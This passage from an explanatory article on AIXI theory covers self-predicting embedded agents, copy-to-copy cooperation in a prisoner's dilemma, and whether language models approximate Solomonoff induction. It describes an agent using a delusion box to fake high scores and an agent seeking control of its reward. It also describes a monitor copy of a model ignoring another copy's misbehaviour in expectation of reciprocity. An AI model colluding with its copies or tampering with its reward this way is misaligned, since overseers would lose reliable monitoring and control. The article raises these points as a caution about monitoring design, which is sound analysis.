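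The theorem allows many goals other than reward but doesn't identify a safe one. The utility function still scores what the agent observes, so an agent with a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations, could get a high score without achieving the intended goal.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe a self-predicting agent whose hypotheses cover whole universes, including the agent itself, how it learns and any other agents. Because the agent could be part of what it predicts, the true universe must be among its hypotheses. The researchers ensure this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach to embeddedness, but note that its agents still have unlimited computing power,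 so it is unclear how they would approach self-improvement.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents learn to predict one another and settle into a pattern in which each does nearly the best it can, given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. In standard game theory, defecting is the better choice whatever the other copy does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate if it thinks they are more than about 71% likely to choose alike.

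The universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. Meulemans and colleagues present it as a route to cooperation, but cooperation between AIs isn't always good for people. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the monitor might ignore misbehaviour because it expects the other copy to do the same for it. The paper doesn't prove this would happen, but its theory is a reason not to treat copies as independent monitors. The theory doesn't weaken the argument about tampering, since an agent that understands its place in the world can still want control of its reward.

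### Language models

Language models are first trained to predict text, which resembles what AIXI's predictive part does. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of universal computers to bring them closer to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Wan and Mei claim that ordinary training on text already approximates it. Genewein and colleagues argue more cautiously that training on internet-scale data can be seen as universal compression with limited resources.

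Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, arguing that the training objective rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data and doesn't require it to give shorter programs more weight. They tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on digits generated by small programs. Their baseline was a simple method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. A mixture of hypotheses that gave this method 10% of its weight could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the baseline and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

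The 10% figure is arbitrary, since a universal prior could give the simple method much less weight. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the method between 1/128 and 1/8,192 of its weight. Other models kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the comparison with Solomonoff induction. But the models were fairly small and the task was artificial, and Zenil and colleagues say that newer systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical.

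A language-model agent also differs from AIXI because it learns to predict whole transcripts, which contain its own actions as well as the world's responses. This makes it more like joint AIXI or the agents described by Meulemans and colleagues, who offer their theory as a model of such systems. Suwandi warns that learning to predict transcripts doesn't guarantee correct predictions of what an action would cause.

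The reward-based training that follows fits the theory less well, partly for the reason Turner gave. Meulemans and colleagues add that it typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point, whereas AIXI uses its model to look ahead. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such training teaches a model to plan implicitly. Systems resemble AIXI more closely when developers add an explicit search through possible plans.

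AIXI also never stops learning, so Genewein and colleagues say one should compare it with a model's architecture and training method, not with a finished model. On this view, a theorem about endless experience may describe where continued training leads, but it implies little about a model whose training has ended.
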